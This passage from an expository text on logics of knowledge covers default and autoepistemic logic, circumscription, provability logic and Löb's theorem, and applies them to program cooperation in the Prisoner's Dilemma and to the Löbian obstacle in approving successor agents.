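- ¬Kφ for every sentence φ not in E

In other words, we add to the theory a complete report of what the guess contains and leaves out, and the consequences must match the guess. In practice we need only guess the truth values of the K-formulas that occur in T. For the robot the only one is K¬v:

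- **Guess that K¬v is true.** Then ¬K¬v → v gives no information about the corridor and ¬v doesn't follow, so the guess is wrong.
- **Guess that K¬v is false.** Then v follows and ¬v does not, so the guess is right.

Adding ¬v to the robot's premises reverses which guess is right. If we guess that K¬v is false, both v and ¬v follow, so the robot believes ¬v and the guess is wrong. If we guess that K¬v is true, the guess is right because ¬v is a premise.

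The agreement with default logic suggests a general translation. Konolige (1988), in *On The Relation Between Default and Autoepistemic Logic*, compares the two logics and offers one. It turns the default rule α : β₁, …, βₙ / γ into the sentence:

(Kα ∧ ¬K¬β₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬K¬βₙ) → γ

For ⊤ : v / v this gives ¬K¬v → v, if we leave out K⊤, which is always true.

### Theories that mention their own theorems

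Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński, in *Reiter’s Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, read both logics as ways of writing theories that refer to their own theorems. On this reading Kφ means "this theory entails φ", and the robot's sentence means that if this theory doesn't entail ¬v, then v. Such self-reference recalls the Liar. Leaving the robot's premises aside, we can compare two theories of one sentence each:

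| Theory | Similar sentence about truth | Expansions | Default rule | Extensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kp → p | "This sentence is true" | two, one with p and one without | p : / p | one, without p |
| ¬Kp → p | "This sentence is false" | none | ⊤ : ¬p / p | none |

The theory whose only sentence is ¬Kp → p fails in both logics. If the theory doesn't entail p, the sentence yields p, but if the theory does entail p, the sentence doesn't support p, and nothing else does.

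Autoepistemic logic and default logic treat Kp → p differently. In autoepistemic logic, if we guess that Kp is true, p follows, which confirms the guess, but if we guess that Kp is false, p doesn't follow, which confirms that guess too. In default logic, the corresponding rule p : / p has no justifications, so we always keep it, but we need p before we can apply it, so we can't use it to derive p. Denecker and colleagues think default logic is right here, since "if p is a theorem, then p" gives no reason to accept p.

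They allow that self-supporting beliefs make sense for some agents. A patient who believes she is getting better may become optimistic, and her optimism may make her better, which is how they explain the placebo effect. Moore's expansions fit this case well. But a theorem needs a derivation that doesn't start by assuming its conclusion.

The example also shows that Konolige's translation is not correct in general, because it turns a theory with one extension into one with two expansions. Georg Gottlob found a correct translation in 1995. *Uniform semantic treatment of default and autoepistemic logics* reports that this translation is not modular and that Gottlob proved no modular translation exists. A modular translation would handle the default rules separately from the ordinary premises, so we could add a premise such as ¬v without translating the rules again.

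Denecker and colleagues argue that the mistake was in the comparison, not in Konolige's translation. For every default theory, applying a test like Reiter's to the translated theory gives results that match the extensions of the original. In this test, we may take from the guess only claims about what the theory does not entail, and we must derive everything else. Konolige had found the same difference in 1992. In autoepistemic logic, an agent may assume that it believes something and use this assumption to derive the belief, whereas in default logic it may assume only that it lacks beliefs. *Nonmonotonic Logic* (Straßer 2025) demonstrates translations among three large families of nonmonotonic logics.

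### Why the rules can't simply run step by step

Extensions and expansions are descriptions of a finished set of beliefs. They don't tell us how an agent could reach it, and applying the rules in steps, as the robot applies modus ponens, can go wrong. Denecker and colleagues give a theory with three sentences:

- a
- ¬Ka → b
- Kb → b

The theory entails a, so the second sentence should never apply, and the third gives b only if the agent already believes b. The agent should therefore believe a but not b. But suppose it starts with no beliefs and applies all three sentences at each step. At step 1 it gets a from the first sentence, and it also gets b from the second because it doesn't yet believe a. At step 2 it believes a, so the second sentence no longer supports b. But by then it also believes b, so the third sentence gives it b again at this and every later step.

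Denecker and colleagues avoid this with a procedure that treats Ka as neither true nor false until something settles it. When nothing more can be settled, the procedure assumes ignorance where this is consistent. For the three sentences, it first establishes Ka, which makes the second sentence irrelevant. Only the third sentence is then relevant to b, so under this procedure the theory doesn't entail b. When default rules conflict, as the two about the key do, the procedure may leave some questions open. Denecker and colleagues recommend writing theories for which it settles every question, because such a theory has exactly one extension.

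### "Most corridors are clear" says something else

Reiter introduced default rules to formalise statements such as "most birds can fly". He took this to mean that if something is a bird, we may infer that it can fly unless we have information to the contrary. Denecker and colleagues argue that the two statements differ, and that default logic captures only the second.

Either statement can be true without the other. Suppose 95% of corridors are clear, but one is blocked and the robot has no evidence of this. Then "most corridors are clear" is true, while "any corridor that I can't show to be blocked is clear" is false. If instead most corridors are blocked and the robot has a complete list of the blocked ones, the first statement is false and the second is true.

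Default logic can draw conclusions that a "most" statement doesn't support. Suppose most Republicans are hawks, most Quakers are doves, nobody is both a hawk and a dove, and Richard Nixon was both a Republican and a Quaker. The corresponding default rules give two extensions, one in which Nixon is a hawk and one in which he is a dove. Denecker and colleagues think it more rational to apply neither rule, because we know in advance that at least one of them is wrong about Nixon, and both may be. Even a sceptical reasoner, who accepts only what is in every extension, concludes too much, since "Nixon is a hawk or a dove" is in both.

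Default rules can also miss conclusions that "most" does support. Suppose most Swedes are blond, most Japanese people have black hair, and Boris is Swedish or Japanese. We can reasonably guess that his hair is blond or black. But neither default rule applies, because we can derive neither that Boris is Swedish nor that he is Japanese. The robot misses u for the same reason. We could add a combined rule for people who are Swedish or Japanese, but we would need yet another rule to guess that Boris is Japanese after learning that he has black hair.

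This criticism does not apply to claim 6, because the claim describes the robot's policy, not how often corridors are clear. Denecker and colleagues accept default rules for policies and conventions. For example, if an airport's customs database records nationality only for passengers who are not American, a default rule can correctly assign American nationality to any passenger whose nationality is missing.

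The policy does affect claim 5, that everything the robot derives is true. If the corridor is blocked and nobody has told the robot, it derives the false conclusion v from six true premises. In the autoepistemic version, the robot has a seventh premise, ¬K¬v → v, which is false.

Default reasoning can also make an agent's beliefs inconsistent. Perlis, in *On the Consistency of Commonsense Reasoning*, considers agents that can recall their default conclusions and believe that these are error-prone. Suppose a robot assumes that each of 100 corridors is clear, remembers these assumptions, and believes that at least one is wrong. Its beliefs are then inconsistent. Default logic can prevent this if we add the premise that at least one corridor is blocked. But the theory then has 100 extensions, each with a different blocked corridor, so a sceptical robot no longer assumes that any particular corridor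 is clear. Perlis concludes that a theory of commonsense reasoning has to explain how agents cope with inconsistent beliefs.

### Proving that an agent lacks a belief

An observer may need a nonmonotonic rule to conclude that an agent lacks a belief, even if the agent itself makes no assumptions. Let B mean "the robot believes", and suppose an observer knows that the robot believes the six premises. It doesn't follow that the robot lacks the belief ¬v, because it might have more premises than the observer knows about. A monotonic rule can't justify adding that conclusion. If ¬B¬v followed from what the observer knows, it would still follow after the observer learned B¬v, and the description of a possible robot would be contradictory. McCarthy recalls in *Modal Knowledge Axioms and Their Translation to First Order Logic* (1981) that he put off publishing a modal logic of knowledge from about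 1960 because he couldn't prove that someone doesn't know something.

The observer needs a premise that the list is complete. Konolige (1982), in *Circumscriptive Ignorance*, studies inferences that start from a limit on the information, resources or strategies available. This is one of many ways to show that an agent doesn't know something; people also reason about the limits of their own memory, for example. Konolige applies the idea to the puzzle of the wise men, where each "no" depends on the man having no information except the spots he sees and what he has heard.

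*All I Know* (Levesque, 1987) makes it possible to state, inside a logic of belief, that a sentence is all an agent believes. The longer *All I know* (1990) writes this as Oφ, and uses Bφ to say that the agent believes φ. Bφ requires φ to be true in every accessible world. Oφ also requires every world where φ is true to be accessible, so the agent rules out only the worlds where φ is false.

Let Γ again be the robot's six premises joined by "and". Three assignments to the letters p to u make Γ true, and v can be true or false in each case, so Γ is true in six worlds. From OΓ, an observer can prove what the robot doesn't believe:

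1. All six worlds are accessible, by the meaning of O.
2. In one of them, s and v are true and t is false.
3. Since ¬v is false in that world, ¬B¬v.
4. Since t is false in that world, ¬Bt.
5. In another of the six, s is false, so ¬Bs.

The same premise gives B(s ∨ t), so the logic correctly describes a robot that believes the key is on the desk or in the drawer without believing either one.

The operator can also describe the robot's assumption. From O(Γ ∧ (¬B¬v → v)), we can prove Bv:

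1. Suppose B¬v. Then ¬B¬v → v is true in every world, because its "if" part is false.
2. So the accessible worlds are the six where Γ is true.
3. But v is true in three of these, which contradicts B¬v.
4. So ¬B¬v. Since ¬B¬v → v is true in every accessible world, v is too, and therefore Bv.

If the robot learns that the corridor is blocked, we instead describe it with O(Γ ∧ ¬v ∧ (¬B¬v → v)), which entails B¬v. The two descriptions can't both be true, so learning replaces one premise about the robot with another. The logic stays monotonic. Levesque said he aimed to capture such reasoning using only the classical notions of satisfiability, validity and implication.

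His operator imposes the same condition on accessible worlds as Moore's expansions, so it treats self-supporting beliefs the same way. O(Bp → p) can be true of an agent whether or not it believes p. O(¬Bp → p) is true of no agent.

### Circumscription

An observer who uses quotation can get the missing premises from another nonmonotonic method, McCarthy's circumscription. It strengthens a statement about a predicate by adding that the predicate applies to as few things as the statement allows. If A(P) is the statement, and X < P means that P applies to everything X applies to and to at least one more thing, the result is:

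A(P) ∧ ¬∃X(A(X) ∧ X < P)

Brewka and colleagues show that circumscribing P in P(a) ∧ P(b) lets us conclude that only a and b have the property P. Similarly, if we circumscribe FACT in a list of the robot's six known premises, we can conclude that it has no others. We can then circumscribe PR in the two axioms that make every premise provable and describe modus ponens. It follows that the robot can derive only what its premises and modus ponens produce, which the observer earlier stated with an induction schema. Claim 4 then follows.

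Circumscription also works with incomplete lists. If the observer knows only that the robot has a or b as a premise, they can conclude by circumscription that it has exactly one of them. If the observer later learns of another premise, they add it to the statement and circumscribe again, and some of the old conclusions may no longer follow.

### Limited reasoners that make assumptions

Default logic, autoepistemic logic and Levesque's operator all describe perfect reasoners. Every extension of the robot's theory contains u, and OΓ implies Bu, even though the robot never derives u. Perlis criticises the standard default formalisms for idealising the agent as an "omnithinker".

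The idealisation gives the wrong answer to claim 6 when the robot has the extra premises s → ¬v and t → ¬v. Reiter's test then discards the default rule, but the actual robot still assumes v.

We can correct this by changing the last step of Reiter's test so that we collect only what follows by modus ponens and the remaining default rules, without the rest of classical logic. Now take as a guess the eight premises together with q, r and v. None of these eleven sentences is ¬v, so we keep the default rule and get the same eleven sentences back. This extension correctly describes the robot. The robot's beliefs are inconsistent, since they include v and its premises imply ¬v, but the robot never finds this out.

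With the weaker test, normal default rules no longer guarantee an extension. Suppose the robot has the premise v → ¬v and the rule ⊤ : v / v. Classical logic derives ¬v from the premise alone, so under the ordinary test we discard the rule and there is an extension. The robot, however, can't derive ¬v until it has v. If ¬v is not in the guess, we keep the rule and get v, then ¬v. If ¬v is in the guess, we discard the rule and get neither. In both cases the result contradicts the guess, so there is no extension. The robot's designer has to decide whether to keep an assumption that leads to its own denial. Claim 6 doesn't settle this, because it doesn't specify whether a derivation of ¬v may use v.

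It also matters when the robot checks for ¬v. Suppose the robot instead has the extra premise r → ¬v, perhaps because the cleaners block the corridor later in the day. It derives r at step 2 and ¬v at step 3. Since it can derive ¬v, under claim 6 it never assumes v. To follow claim 6, the robot has to finish all its reasoning before it assumes v. A more practical robot checks only whether ¬v is in its current stock, so it assumes v up to step 2 and drops it at step 3.

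Step logic describes practical agents that draw conclusions over time. *A Preliminary Excursion into Step logics* points out that such an agent has only finitely many beliefs at any moment, so it can compute what it does and doesn't believe. An agent that never runs out of new conclusions can't wait until it has drawn them all.

### The cost of checking for the contrary

Perlis divides a default inference into parts. The agent recognises that it doesn't know the contrary, draws a tentative conclusion, starts to treat it as true, and later withdraws it if necessary. He attributes the computational difficulty of default reasoning to the first part.

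Brewka and colleagues report that for propositional default theories, which have no quantifiers, deciding whether a theory has an extension, or whether some extension contains a given sentence, is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Deciding whether all extensions contain the sentence is Π₂ᴾ-complete. The same results hold for expansions in autoepistemic logic.

Σ₂ᴾ is the class of problems for which a computer could check a short proposed solution in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to NP-complete questions. Π₂ᴾ contains the same problems with the "yes" and "no" answers swapped. Complete problems in these classes are harder than ordinary propositional reasoning if a widely held conjecture is true, but a computer can still solve them with a polynomial amount of memory.

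Reasoning with default rules is computationally hard for two independent reasons. The agent must work out what follows classically from its beliefs, and it must choose which default rules to apply. Even if a computer could decide classical consequence in a single step, choosing the rules would still be as hard as NP-complete problems or their complements. However, default logic can represent some information in exponentially less space than classical logic.

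With quantifiers, the problems become undecidable in a stronger sense than classical first-order logic is. A program that lists every first-order proof will eventually find a proof of any sentence that follows from given premises, although it may run forever if the sentence doesn't follow. No program can do this for default logic, because applying ⊤ : v / v requires establishing that ¬v does not follow, and no program can confirm this in every case where it is true. Circumscription has the same limitation, and so does autoepistemic logic with quantifiers, even if K never applies to a formula with a free variable.

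The example robot avoids these problems because its reasoning is weak. Modus ponens gives it only the "then" part of a conditional it already has, so every sentence it derives is part of one of its premises. It runs out of new conclusions after at most as many steps as there are such parts, and can then check whether ¬v is among its sentences.

### Is the nonmonotonic logic necessary?

An observer with a complete description of the robot doesn't need nonmonotonic rules. With quotation, claim 6 is an ordinary first-order formula:

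ASSUMES(R, 'v') ↔ ¬PR(R, '¬v')

The observer can prove ¬PR(R, '¬v') by the same induction as claim 4, since ¬v is not among the robot's eight sentences, so the robot assumes v. If the robot learns that the corridor is blocked, the observer starts from a new list of premises and proves PR(R, '¬v') instead. The robot's conclusions change nonmonotonically, but the observer uses only classical logic to describe them.

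The formula is too simple for a robot that derives further conclusions from its assumptions, since those conclusions may support or prevent other assumptions. Describing such a robot requires something like Reiter's fixed points, called extensions. But Reiter used ordinary mathematics about sets of sentences both to define extensions and to prove his theorems about them. Default logic therefore gives the observer a convenient, well-studied definition, but not a new means of proof.

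A human observer with an incomplete description can supply the missing premise by asserting that the list is complete, with Levesque's operator or a first-order axiom, and can withdraw the assertion if it proves wrong. A second robot that watches the first can't rely on a person to add and withdraw the premise. If the second robot concludes that the first doesn't know where the key is, and then hears the first say "the key is in the office", it has to give up its conclusion and the assumption behind it. The second robot therefore needs a nonmonotonic procedure for revising its own beliefs, even if every sentence it uses to describe the first belongs to classical logic.

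## What can an agent prove about its own proofs?

An agent can also reason about its own deductive process if its language can describe the proofs it constructs. The example robot's language can't do this, so we replace the robot with an agent that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, as in Garrabrant and colleagues' standard example. The language of Peano arithmetic can describe proofs because numbers can code sentences and proofs. This agent eventually derives everything that follows from its axioms, and it can make claims about itself like the six test claims. But it can't prove some of these claims even when they are true.

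Let □φ abbreviate the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of φ in Peano arithmetic". For this agent, □φ means "I can derive φ".

### Three conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists three conditions that Martin Löb formulated in 1955. They hold for all sentences φ and ψ:

1. If the agent proves φ, it also proves □φ.
2. The agent proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
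3. The agent proves □φ → □□φ.

The first condition holds because a proof of φ has a code number, and the agent can check by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. The second holds because joining proofs of φ → ψ and φ and applying modus ponens once gives a proof of ψ. The third condition is that the agent can prove the first condition about itself.

Condition 1 is weaker than the sentence φ → □φ, which means that if φ is true, the agent can derive it. The agent can't prove this for every φ, because some arithmetical truths have no proof in Peano arithmetic.

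### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if the agent proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ. To see why, suppose that the agent proves □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ for which it also proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). In words, ψ means "if I can derive this sentence, then φ". The agent can now reason as follows:

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ), by the choice of ψ.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from 1 by condition 1.
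3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from 2 by condition 2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from 3 by condition 2.
5. □ψ → □□ψ, by condition 3.
6. □ψ → □φ, from 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → φ, from 6 and the assumption □φ → φ.
8. ψ, from 7 by the choice of ψ.
9. □ψ, from 8 by condition 1.
10. φ, from 7 and 9.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ. Line 7 introduces the assumption that φ is true if it has a proof, and by line 10 the agent has proved φ.

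Gödel had shown that a sentence equivalent to "I am not provable" is true but has no proof. In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to "I am provable" has a proof, and Löb showed that it does. Since the agent proves H ↔ □H, it proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem also follows. Let ⊥ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means that the agent never derives a contradiction. If the agent proves this, then by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥. So a consistent agent can't prove its own consistency.

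### What this means for the test claims

The observer wrote claim 5, that everything the robot derives is true, as one formula with a truth predicate. By Tarski's theorem, arithmetic can't define such a predicate for its own sentences, so our new agent has to make the claim about itself one sentence at a time, as □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it can prove □φ → φ only when it can already prove φ, and then it doesn't need □φ → φ to get φ.

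However, the agent doesn't have to distrust itself. To prove that □φ → φ is false, it would have to prove both □φ and ¬φ, which it never does if its theorems are true. It can't settle the question. An observer can settle it with a stronger theory that adds □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ. Löb's theorem doesn't affect the observer's earlier proof of claim 5 about the robot, because that proof was about a different and much weaker reasoner.

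The result for claim 4 is worse. Suppose the agent could prove that it never derives some sentence φ. Since everything follows from a contradiction, it can prove □⊥ → □φ, and so it could prove ¬□⊥, which states its own consistency. A consistent agent can't prove that, so it can't prove of any sentence, not even 0 = 1, that it will never derive it.

| Claim, made by the agent about itself | When the agent can prove it |
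|---|---|
| 1. φ is one of my axioms. | whenever it is true |
| 2. I can derive φ. | whenever it is true |
| 3. I have φ by step 2 but not by step 1. | whenever it is true |
| 4. I never derive φ. | never, if the agent is consistent |
| 5. If I derive φ, then φ is true. | only if it proves φ |
| 6. I assume v, because I can't derive ¬v. | never, if the agent is consistent |

The last line follows from the result for claim 4. If we give the agent the robot's policy about the corridor, the agent can't prove that the policy allows the assumption.

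### Provability logic

The three conditions resemble principles for the knowledge operator: necessitation, axiom K and axiom 4. Provability logic, or GL after Gödel and Löb, treats the box as a modal operator. It contains the tautologies, modus ponens, necessitation, axiom K and one new axiom:

□(□φ → φ) → □φ

This is Löb's theorem as a sentence that the agent itself can prove. Axiom 4 needn't be listed separately, since it follows from the others. The truthfulness axiom, □φ → φ, isn't in GL, and adding it would lead to a contradiction:

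1. □⊥ → ⊥, by truthfulness.
2. □(□⊥ → ⊥), from 1 by necessitation.
3. □⊥, from 2 by the new axiom.
4. ⊥, from 1 and 3.

In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that a modal formula is a theorem of GL if and only if Peano arithmetic proves every sentence we get from it by replacing its letters with arithmetical sentences and its boxes with the provability predicate. *A primer on provability logic* points out that users of GL therefore don't need to remember its axioms. They can show that a formula is a theorem of GL by arguing that Peano arithmetic proves the corresponding claims about proofs.

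GL also has a possible-worlds semantics. Accessibility must be transitive, as axiom 4 requires, and there must be no endless chain of worlds, each accessible from the one before. The second condition means that no world is accessible from itself, whereas truthfulness would require every world to be. In a model with one world and no accessible worlds, □p is true because no accessible world makes p false. But p can be false there, so □p → p is not a theorem. If a world has two accessible worlds, one where p is true and one where p is false, then neither □p nor □¬p is true at the first world, so □p ∨ □¬p isn't a theorem either. By Solovay's theorem, there is therefore an arithmetical sentence that Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes.

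A program can decide whether any formula is a theorem of GL by searching for a finite tree of worlds that makes it false. This problem is PSPACE-complete, as it is for many logics of knowledge. Peano arithmetic is undecidable, so no program can determine for every formula whether it is a theorem of Peano arithmetic.

The box of GL adds no expressive power, because once we choose arithmetical sentences for its sentence letters, every formula of GL abbreviates a sentence of first-order arithmetic. Supporters of operators and supporters of predicates therefore have little to argue about here, because the provability predicate defines the box, and the box makes the general laws easier to find and check.

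GL leaves out much of what the predicate can express. It has no variables for sentences and no way to mention the length of a proof. Its laws are also the same for Peano arithmetic and many other theories, so we can't tell from them which axioms an agent has. Adding quantifiers removes GL's main advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986 that no program can list all the laws of provability in a modal language with quantifiers.

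In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that self-reference can be eliminated in GL when a letter p is defined by a formula in which p occurs only inside boxes. We can then replace the definition with an equivalent formula that doesn't contain p. For example, if p ↔ ¬□p, then p is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so Gödel's sentence "I am not provable" amounts to "arithmetic is consistent". A program can calculate these p-free formulas, and any two solutions for the same definition are equivalent.

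### Cooperating because of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses these results to work out how agents behave when each can reason about the other's program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, both get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

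Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program can then follow the rule of cooperating only with exact copies of itself, and two such copies get 2 each. But changing even a comment in one copy makes both defect. Simulating the opponent instead doesn't work, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

Barasz and colleagues instead consider a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look possible, since each program waits for a proof about the other. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first. Peano arithmetic proves each of these lines:

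1. □B → A and □A → B, from the two programs.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), from 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of both gives a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, from 4 by Löb's theorem.

So both programs cooperate. They need not share code or even a programming language, because the proof depends only on line 1. The proof also doesn't depend on what "cooperate" means. If each program instead defected exactly when it could prove that the other would defect, the same five lines would prove that both defect.

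If everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. We can rely on this as observers, but arithmetic can't prove it. DefectBot, for example, always defects. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if arithmetic proves that DefectBot cooperates. Arithmetic can refute that claim, so it could prove it only if arithmetic were inconsistent. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot would therefore mean proving that arithmetic is consistent.

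This matters for the design of a better agent. FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues design PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates with an opponent if two conditions hold:

- Peano arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- Peano arithmetic, with its own consistency added as an axiom, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

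The second condition excludes CooperateBot. It needs the extra axiom because otherwise there would be no proof that FairBot, or PrudentBot itself, defects against DefectBot.

| Opponent | FairBot's choice | PrudentBot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | cooperate | defect |
| DefectBot | defect | defect |
| FairBot | cooperate | cooperate |
| PrudentBot | cooperate | cooperate |

We can describe each of these agents by a formula of GL. FairBot's formula means "I cooperate if and only if □(my opponent cooperates with me)". Two such formulas define the agents' choices in terms of each other, and de Jongh and Sambin's result gives a single solution. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that calculates this solution and used the program to check the results.

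No agent of this kind, including PrudentBot, does best against every opponent, because for any two that ever behave differently, a third cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues warn that their setting is artificial, because it requires a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and may require impossibly long calculations. Their theorem shows that such cooperation is possible in principle, but it doesn't show that rational players in general will reach it.

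### Approving a successor

Löb's theorem helps the two FairBots because each needs to prove something about only one particular choice, but it causes trouble for an agent trying to approve another agent's choices in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

Their agent takes an action only after proving that the action is safe, meaning that it either achieves the agent's goal or does no harm. One possible action is to build a successor that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. From the successor's program, the parent can prove this for every action b:

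Does(b) → □Safe(b)

To approve the successor, the parent needs to prove Does(b) → Safe(b). The missing step is □Safe(b) → Safe(b), which is claim 5 applied to the parent's own theory. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove this step only for actions it can already prove safe. But a parent that could find all those proofs in advance would have little reason to build a successor. For an action the parent can prove harmful, the missing step is equivalent to ¬□Safe(b), which is claim 4. So the parent can't use this argument to rule out that its successor will do something both would recognise as harmful.

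The parent can approve a successor with a weaker theory if its own theory has axioms stating that the weaker theory proves only truths. That successor can approve only a still weaker one. A parent that starts with ten such levels of trust runs out after ten generations. Starting with infinitely many levels doesn't prevent the levels from running out, because the first successor must be at some lower level, and any descending sequence of levels ends after finitely many generations, even if some of the levels are infinite. Each generation can also prove less than the one before.

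Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, distinguishes this problem from easier versions. Suppose an agent may act once it has proved a sentence A, and it builds an assistant to look for a proof. When the assistant reports success, the agent can conclude □A but not A. The same can happen without an assistant, since a proof of A might be astronomically long even though there is a short proof that it exists. Weaver notes that both cases are easily fixed by changing the rule for acting, for example by letting the agent act on a proof of □A.

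This change isn't enough for a successor with an unlimited range of actions, because each action may be provably safe on its own without a single proof that covers them all. For example, Peano arithmetic can prove, for each number n, that n doesn't code a proof of a contradiction. But it can't prove that no number does, since that would amount to proving its own consistency.

Weaver's solution adds an assertibility predicate to Peano arithmetic. If such a system is sound about arithmetic, it "effectively verifies its own soundness", and Weaver uses this to resolve a range of paradoxes about agents that may act only under exact conditions. But assertibility can't have all the properties we would want from truth, because the Knower paradox would return if the system could prove both that all its theorems are assertible and that whatever is assertible is true.

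Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial solutions that keep the agents' theories from getting weaker. One uses an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., all containing Peano arithmetic. An agent using Tₙ may infer φ from "Tₙ₊₁ proves φ", as long as n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory. An agent can check this condition for any particular n, and it holds for every n if ZF is consistent. Each agent can therefore approve the next. Without the condition, an agent using T₀ could prove that all its own proofs also work in T₁. It could then trust its own theory, which by Löb's theorem would make that theory inconsistent. The condition prevents this because T₀ can't prove that it holds for every n. But T₀ does prove that it fails for some n, so the agent believes that ZF is inconsistent.

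Their other solution adds a number k whose value the theory doesn't specify. If k is greater than zero, an agent may infer from a proof of φ that φ holds with k − 1 in place of k. Each approval lowers k by one, but k can be as large as we like, so the approvals won't run out in practice. It is unclear, though, what an agent would mean by k.

Agents that reason with probabilities may avoid the obstacle entirely. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that it doesn't apply to such agents, though he didn't show that they would approve their successors. Demski and colleagues sketch results showing this approval for agents that maximise expected utility.

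People act on their conclusions without proving their own soundness, and a parent agent could likewise act on any valid proof its successor hands over. This is a reasonable way to use an assistant whose proofs the parent checks before anyone acts on them, but it doesn't tell the parent whether to let a successor act alone. Adding "my theory is sound" as an axiom doesn't either, because it creates a new, stronger theory, and the axiom covers only the old one. An agent with the new theory can trust successors that use the old theory, but not successors like itself.

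### Proofs of limited length

FairBot can't quite be run as a program, because its search for a proof that its opponent cooperates never ends if no such proof exists. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) therefore limits the search to proofs of at most k characters. This version of FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof within the limit and defects otherwise.

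When k is very large, two such programs cooperate. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them, like Critch himself, at first wrongly thought that each program would wait for the other to make the first move, reach its limit and defect.

To prove this, Critch needs a version of Löb's theorem for short proofs. Let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be a formula about the number k. Let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose the agent can prove the following for all k at once:

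□f(k) p(k) → p(k), where f(k) is the limit on the length of the proof

Then there is some number beyond which the agent can prove p(k) for every k.

The words "for all k at once" matter because, for a single sentence φ and a single limit n, the agent can always prove "if φ has a proof of at most n characters, then φ". It checks every string of up to n characters and either finds a proof of φ, which establishes φ, or finds none, which makes the "if" part false. But this check takes far too long for large n, and each limit needs its own check. A parent that wants to approve a successor without repeating its work needs a general argument, and Critch's theorem applies to those. Limiting the length of proofs therefore makes the FairBots practical to define but does not remove the obstacle to approving successors.

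Critch's main result also applies to agents other than FairBot. He calls an agent fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within a length limit, that its opponent cooperates. The limit increases with the length of the opponent's program. Any two fair agents cooperate with each other if their limits are large enough and increase fast enough with the length of the opponent's program.

### Do the standard logics of knowledge become inconsistent?

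The proof of Löb's theorem used three conditions and one self-referential sentence, and nothing else about arithmetic. Ahrenbach applies it to knowledge and belief. Many of the standard logics contain necessitation, axiom K and axiom 4. If we add sentences like ψ, with ψ ↔ (Bψ → φ), then Löb's theorem holds for B too. For belief, KD45 also has axiom D, which rules out contradictory beliefs:

1. ¬B⊥, by axiom D.
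2. B⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to 1.
3. B(B⊥ → ⊥), from 2 by necessitation.
4. B⊥, from 3 by Löb's theorem.

Lines 1 and 4 contradict each other. The knowledge logics S4 and S5 contain Kφ → φ. Necessitation then gives K(Kφ → φ), and Löb's theorem gives Kφ, for every φ. Ahrenbach concludes that these logics can't describe agents that think about self-referential sentences, as people do.

He proposes two replacements. Both keep the principles that knowledge is true, that agents believe what they know, and that they have no contradictory beliefs. Both drop axioms 4 and 5, so agents need not know what they know or believe that they believe it. Instead, each adds a weaker link between belief and knowledge:

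- Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ: if an agent believes φ, it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ.
- Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ: if an agent believes φ, it doesn't know that it fails to know φ.

Ahrenbach rejects the stronger principle that agents believe they know whatever they believe (Bφ → BKφ), because it would bring back axiom 4 for belief.

A defender of the standard logics can answer that they contain no sentences like ψ. For any formula ψ, the biconditional is a theorem of S5 only if φ is too, so the argument can't begin. Ahrenbach anticipates this answer and replies that a logic without such sentences is too weak to describe human-like agents. He adds that logicians already use a kind of self-reference to define common knowledge, since "φ is common knowledge" is equivalent to "φ is true, and everyone knows that φ is common knowledge".

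The example of common knowledge doesn't support his conclusion. S5 with common knowledge is consistent, since the eight colourings in the wise men puzzle are a model of it. In the definition of common knowledge, the claim that refers to itself never appears under a negation or in the "if" part of a conditional. In ψ ↔ (Bψ → φ), it appears in the "if" part, which makes the trouble possible.

Ahrenbach's own logics also fail his test, because they keep both truthfulness and necessitation for K. If the language contains a sentence D with D ↔ ¬KD, those two principles lead to the Knower paradox in six lines, without axiom K or axiom 4. Dropping axiom 4 blocks the proof of Löb's theorem, but not this shorter contradiction. His logics are consistent only if we leave out such sentences, and then S4, S5 and KD45 are consistent too. Ahrenbach's argument does show that a designer can't add unrestricted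 self-reference to the standard logics and keep all their axioms.

### Naming the proof

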